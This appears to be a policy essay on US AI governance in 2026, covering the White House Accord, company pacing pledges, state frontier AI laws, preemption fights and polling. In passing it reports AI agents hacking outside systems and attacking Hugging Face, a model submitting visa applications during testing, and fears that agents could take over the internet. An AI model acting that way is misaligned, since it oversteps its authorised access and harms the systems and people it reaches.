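In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to evaluate, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June set up voluntary early access for national security agencies. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release.

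A model release explains the timing better than the worsening of public opinion does. The Future of Life Institute's statement, Hardin (2026), *White House working group on AI*, called Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call because of the damage it could have done to the internet. The public had little chance to judge what the companies had agreed to, since the framework behind the June order was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

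### Nine hours in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed a three-step plan for slowing the development of the most capable models. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two depend on other companies and governments.

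Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI by 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. None of the endorsements included a specific promise about the speed of development, but Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

Polls taken after the September warnings can't have prompted the essay, because interviews for the first such American poll began the day after it was published. Amodei gave two reasons for writing it. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, as models helped to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

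People inside the companies were already discussing pacing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that Altman had said development might have to slow. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. His resignation may explain why Amodei published that week, but not why Amodei favoured slowing down.

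### The White House Accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
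2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links that wording to the summer's disclosures. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

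Public worry and a coming election were both plausible pressures. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17–20 September in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought slowing AI would be good. Reuters gave no earlier figures for either question, so the poll doesn't show whether worry had risen. The story also describes the backlash against data centers as a political challenge for Republicans before the midterms.

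The accord had no dates at first. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that in October, after one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during testing, the government's AI task force told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour at once. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

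*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's deadlines, which were set on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines were set a month after the midterms, so fear of losing votes in November can't explain them. If the accord had been only an election gesture, the White House could have let it drop.

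### Do promises come faster than laws?

| From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon's resignation | Amodei's essay | 4 days |
| Coxon's resignation | White House Accord | 21 days |
| Anthropic's first disclosure of a break-in | Amodei's essay | 44 days |
| One-sentence statement on extinction, May 2023 | White House commitments | 52 days |
| ChatGPT's release | White House commitments | 233 days |
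| AI amendment to the Illinois bill | Governor's signature | 56 days |
| SB 53 proposed | SB 53 signed | About 7 months |
| RAISE Act proposed | RAISE Act signed | About 9 months |
| EU AI Act proposed | EU AI Act in force | 39 months |

In 2026, companies made promises within days or weeks of alarming events, but there were so many such events that summer that almost any promise would have come within weeks of one. How quickly promises came in 2023 depends on which event we count from. If we count from ChatGPT, the White House commitments took about as long as a California law. This comparison makes laws look faster than they were, because it starts when a bill was proposed and leaves out any delay before that.

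The accord may have been quick because its drafters, like those of the Illinois law, could draw on earlier texts. The 2023 commitments already included testing by outside experts, and Illinois had just made yearly independent audits compulsory. Promises do clearly take effect faster than laws. The accord's auditors should be in place 114 days after Coxon resigned, while audits under the Illinois law don't begin until 2028.

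### How far companies kept earlier promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies in 2025 on how well their public conduct matched the 2023 White House commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well without describing how could still score low.

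The Seoul promises also had a mixed record. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, about ten of them from the original 16. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments.

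In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

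Anthropic has at least started on its September promise. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company.

### A response to worry or a way to avoid rules?

Worried customers, voters and staff may have pushed companies into making safety commitments. The strongest evidence is that two came in September 2026, as AI was rising among the public's priorities. At the signing, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in AI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

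The content of the promises fits this explanation less well. Jobs are Americans' most widespread worry about AI, and much of the local opposition to data centers is about electricity bills, but none of the accord's four layers deals with either. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The accord covers some misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological threats, but its wording on hacking is about models acting alone. Its list of dangers resembles the concerns specialists had raised and the problems seen in the summer's incidents, rather than the concerns found in polls.

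Companies may instead make safety promises to avoid binding rules. Berkowitz thinks publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. When the chief executives endorsed pacing, Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed banning superintelligence, and members of Congress were pressing to stay in session so they could act on AI. Basu says the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response. Brockman is also a donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that campaigns for light regulation. This account explains both the Seoul commitments, which came when public worry was falling and laws were advancing, and the loosening of commitments in 2025 and 2026, when federal rules looked unlikely.

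A wish to avoid rules explains Anthropic's behaviour less well, because the company has asked for more of them. After backing the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, Anthropic asked for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. In the November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages where he says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that following the law shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits.

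Anthropic could still gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, which would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown were a bid to have regulators protect them from competitors.

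OpenAI's case is less clear. In June it published a blueprint for federal rules that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company was asking for binding rules, but of a kind it could already accept, since it had supported the Illinois bill.

If companies did hope that promises would replace laws, it hasn't worked in the states. SB 53 made the voluntary frameworks a legal duty, and the accord's text leaves open the possibility that its measures should eventually become law. Congress, though, has passed no law on frontier AI, and Trump's position is that the companies should police themselves.

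Few Americans are likely to accept that. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Since 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, at least 60% must both distrust these leaders and want compulsory standards. An auditor who publishes critical findings might win some of them over, but the accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor and sets no date for a report.

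## What closes a policy window on AI?

Several American states have passed frontier AI laws since 2025. Congress has not, although most of the public wants rules. A policy window can close because the parties take opposite sides, organised opponents block each proposal, attention moves on, or some visible action convinces people that the government has dealt with the problem.

### When parties take sides

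In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI before the American parties had settled views on it. In December 2021 they emailed all 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices answered. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democratic respondents and 70% of Republican respondents.

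The sample had about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a 16-point gap between the parties, and the survey can rule out only a large disagreement. Legislators interested in AI were probably also the most likely to reply. The parties did differ clearly over methods. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

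The researchers also followed the debates over AI laws in three states. Idaho's 2019 bill dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first said such software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped draft the bill.

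In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Civil rights and consumer groups had testified for it, and insurers had testified against it. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes, though its rules were stricter. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses, both from the security technology industry, opposed it.

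Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can divide the parties: how a bill defines the problem, how strict its methods are, who testifies, and which existing area of policy it falls into. They expect agreement to shrink as the risks become more concrete and AI developers learn to lobby. Because they studied only bills that became law, they can't say how many bills failed because of party division.

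In 2021, a small group of Illinois Republicans voted against requiring employers that rely on AI in hiring to report applicants' race. By 2026 the risks were concrete and the developers had experienced lobbyists, yet the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for a frontier AI bill that requires yearly audits. Strict rules therefore don't always divide the parties. The vote fits the rest of the account better, since neither party has made AI catastrophes its own issue, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

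Alarm about AI also seems to have brought officials together at first. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The table shows the share who thought government should regulate AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
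| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points |

The share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. As with the polls of the general public, two surveys a year apart can't show what caused the change. Most of the officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they risked little by supporting regulation.

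Voters have since divided by party over how dangerous AI is, but much less over whether to regulate it. In early 2026, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight.

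Trust in the regulator may matter more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans about the federal government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat who wants strict rules but doesn't trust Trump's officials to enforce them has a reason to prefer state laws, which makes it harder to agree on a federal bill that overrides them.

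### The fight over state laws

By 2025 technology companies were much better organised than the two witnesses in Colorado had been. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes a pause on state AI laws as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Supporters of preemption argue that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China.

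| Date | Proposal | What it would do to state laws | What it offered in return | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Block state regulation of AI for ten years | Nothing | Passed the House |
| June 2025 | Senate version | The same, for states that want certain federal funds | Money for broadband and AI infrastructure | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Addition to the defence bill | Block state regulation, with no official text | Nothing specified | Left out |
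| December 2025 | Executive order | Challenge state laws in court | A promise of a national framework | In force |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft | Block laws on developing AI models for three years | Audits and duties on catastrophic risk | Not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override state AI laws | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Not passed |

Public opposition had no influence on the first step. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* says Americans were unaware that the House bill contained the moratorium. The institute, which had criticised the moratorium, polled 763 voters with YouGov on 18 June and found 55% opposed, 18% in favour and 27% unsure. Trump voters opposed it by a margin of over 20 points.

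State officials, who stood to lose power, probably mattered more than the polls in the Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI enforcement. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

Even so, the provision nearly survived. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, offered to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed and then withdrew. The music industry in her state had won a law against AI imitations of artists' voices. A few hours later, early on 1 July, the Senate voted to remove the provision, and Cruz voted for removal. He said the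 compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed.

The 99 to 1 result makes the Senate look more united than it was. One senator changed position overnight, and public opinion can't have shifted that quickly. The provision's unpopularity may explain why almost no senator wanted to be on record supporting it when it was going to lose anyway.

Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found that voters opposed putting preemption in a military spending bill by 57% to 19%, and Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%. Congress left it out. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order but can sue without a vote in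 Congress, so public opposition had much less chance of stopping this step. It may have influenced the details, since the order said that any federal law the White House proposed should leave state child safety laws alone.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that offered far more in exchange for preemption. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the leading companies would also be audited twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze on state laws. The September draft went further by giving the federal government power to block the release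 of unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Senate procedure explains these better offers at least as well as public opinion does. The 2025 provision was part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, so its sponsors had to offer Democrats something.

The public's view of preemption is also less settled than the three-to-one polls suggest. On 26 November 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults about the federal government blocking state AI laws. The question didn't mention ten years or a military bill. If the results follow YouGov's usual order of answers, 34% were in favour, 36% were against and 30% weren't sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* shows that 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to lead and 33% weren't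 sure. Yet Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a campaign group's digest, cites a poll in which 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI.

These answers are compatible if people want federal rules but don't want Washington to block state rules in the meantime. None of the questions asked whether people would accept overriding state rules in exchange for strong federal ones, as the 2026 drafts proposed, so opponents of those drafts can't fairly cite the 2025 polls as evidence that the public rejects them.

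So far the dispute has closed the federal window and left the state ones open. Each side can block the other's preferred federal law, while legislatures such as Illinois's keep acting. The midterms may not end the deadlock. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) reports that members of the new Congress want strict AI rules but would have to get them past Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

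### How long attention lasts

Downs's account predicts that interest fades once people see what they would have to give up for a solution. The Senate's attempt to write a broad AI law after ChatGPT's release appears to fit. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a plan for AI law in June 2023 and held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers and campaigners that autumn. He and three other senators published a roadmap in May 2024, but no comprehensive law followed. The share of Americans concerned about extinction from AI fell by ten percentage points between April 2023 and December 2024.

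But other measures went up. Late in 2025, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. According to Pew Research Center, 26% of Americans had heard a lot about AI in December 2022, 33% in August 2023 and 47% in spring 2025. The Pew measure is unlikely to fall, because people don't usually forget having heard a lot about something.

Counts of news stories and internet searches respond faster but are hard to interpret for AI. Many people who search for AI are looking for a chatbot, so searches can grow while interest in the risks shrinks. Google's public data also show searches in each period as a percentage of the busiest period, so a large spike in September 2026 would make the spring of 2023 look quieter than it did before.

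On 14 September 2026, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Two days later, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found more lawmakers willing to regulate but no quick route to a law. Congress passed no safeguards before the election, yet two months after the warnings Londono still thought members were eager to regulate. The legislative calendar may be a bigger obstacle than fading interest, because bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and sponsors have to reintroduce them.

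The effects of a shock can wear off in different ways, as they did with nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan.

- **United States.** Gallup had finished a poll a few days earlier in which 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy. A year later the figure was again 57%. It did fall to 44% in 2016, with no accident to explain it, and had recovered to 61% by 2025.
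- **Britain.** Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the accident and found that British acceptance of nuclear power had held up, while the Japanese had lost trust in its regulation.
- **Japan.** In February 2023, almost 12 years after the accident, a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* for the first time found a majority (51%) in favour of restarting reactors.

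The American polls were a year apart, so they could have missed a drop in support that lasted less than a year. The countries differ most obviously in their distance from the damage. The AI break-ins of 2026 did no visible damage to any town, so the American and British reactions to Fukushima are the closer comparison. That would suggest a short scare, but the 2023 jump in concern about AI has already lasted three years without any disaster.

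Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a law can outlast the public opinion that produced it. On 30 June 2011, 111 days after the Fukushima accident, the Bundestag voted to close all the country's nuclear plants by 2022. When the last plants closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the decision was wrong. The government moved quickly partly because Germany had already passed a phase-out in 2002, which Angela Merkel's coalition had weakened only months before Fukushima. It also faced a regional election 16 days after the accident. The new US Congress, which might write an AI law, first sits 117 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which is longer than Germany took to pass its phase-out.

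### Has any action satisfied the public?

The thermostatic model predicts that support for more regulation will fall after the government visibly adds some. The best test is to poll people on whether the government is doing too little.

The closest thing to a fall in public demand for AI regulation appears in two Pew Research Center surveys, taken before and after President Biden's October 2023 executive order. In July 2023, among Americans who had heard of ChatGPT, 67% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 31% worried more that it would go too far. In August 2024, Pew asked all adults about AI in general, and the figures were 58% and 21%. The second survey let people say they weren't sure, and about a fifth did. Among those who chose a side, the "not far enough" share rose from 68% to 73%. The surveys therefore show no clear drop in concern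 after the order, and their questions differ too much to conclude more.

The reverse test is whether demand rises when government withdraws. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the White House published a plan that opposed regulating AI. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares surveys from March 2024 and August 2025, in which people read balanced arguments before answering:

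| Proposal | March 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that makes important decisions about people must pass a government test before use | 81% | 79% |
| Government may audit such AI and require fixes | 77% | 78% |
| Companies must disclose training data to the government on request | 72% | 74% |
| International treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

Answers to the first three questions barely changed. But someone can keep supporting a particular rule whatever the government does, so these questions can't test the thermostatic model of public opinion. The answers suggest only that the amount of regulation people want has not changed.

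The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks the right question. In February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little. In June and July, after Trump had ordered voluntary early access to new models, 63% of heavy AI users said so, as did 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Unless light users gave very different answers, demand had not dropped. But the June order was a small and little-known step, so the model wouldn't predict much of a fall.

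September's White House Accord was far more visible, but polls published after it don't necessarily measure its effect. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on 8 October that 64% held that view, but the interviews had ended on 28 September, the day before the signing. The poll is therefore a baseline, and repeating it now would show whether the Accord made any difference. Navigator Research interviewed people after the signing, but it had no September figure on support for regulation to compare with.

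No published poll shows support for regulation falling after an AI law or accord. This is only weak evidence against the thermostatic model, because most of the actions so far were obscure, voluntary or limited to one state. A better test would be to ask the "too little" question in Illinois and in a neighbouring state without a similar law, before and after companies in Illinois publish their first audits.

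### When worry gets in the way

Very strong worry could close a window by making people reject anything less than a ban. Some resistance to the June draft fits this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Such a bill loses votes both from people who think it too weak and from people who think it too strong. But the loudest objection was to freezing state laws, which is more about who regulates than how frightened people are. And a year after California's SB 1047 was vetoed, campaigners who had wanted it sponsored the milder SB 53.

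Most worried people also seem open to compromise. In September's Quinnipiac University poll, more people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. When the Program for Public Consultation asked about regulating AI that makes decisions about people, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, but large majorities still chose to regulate it.

The greater danger may be that alarm produces symbolic rules. Politicians under pressure to act quickly tend to pass whatever meets the least resistance, often a duty to inform people. In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notification alone might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that agreement on such rules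 may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a weak rule to head off a stronger one and Democrats accept it as a first step.

The record in Illinois so far supports the Democrats' view that a weak law doesn't close the window, since the legislature added reporting on race in 2021 and compulsory audits of frontier developers in 2026. California will be a clearer test, because a state department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, and the legislature can adopt or ignore them.
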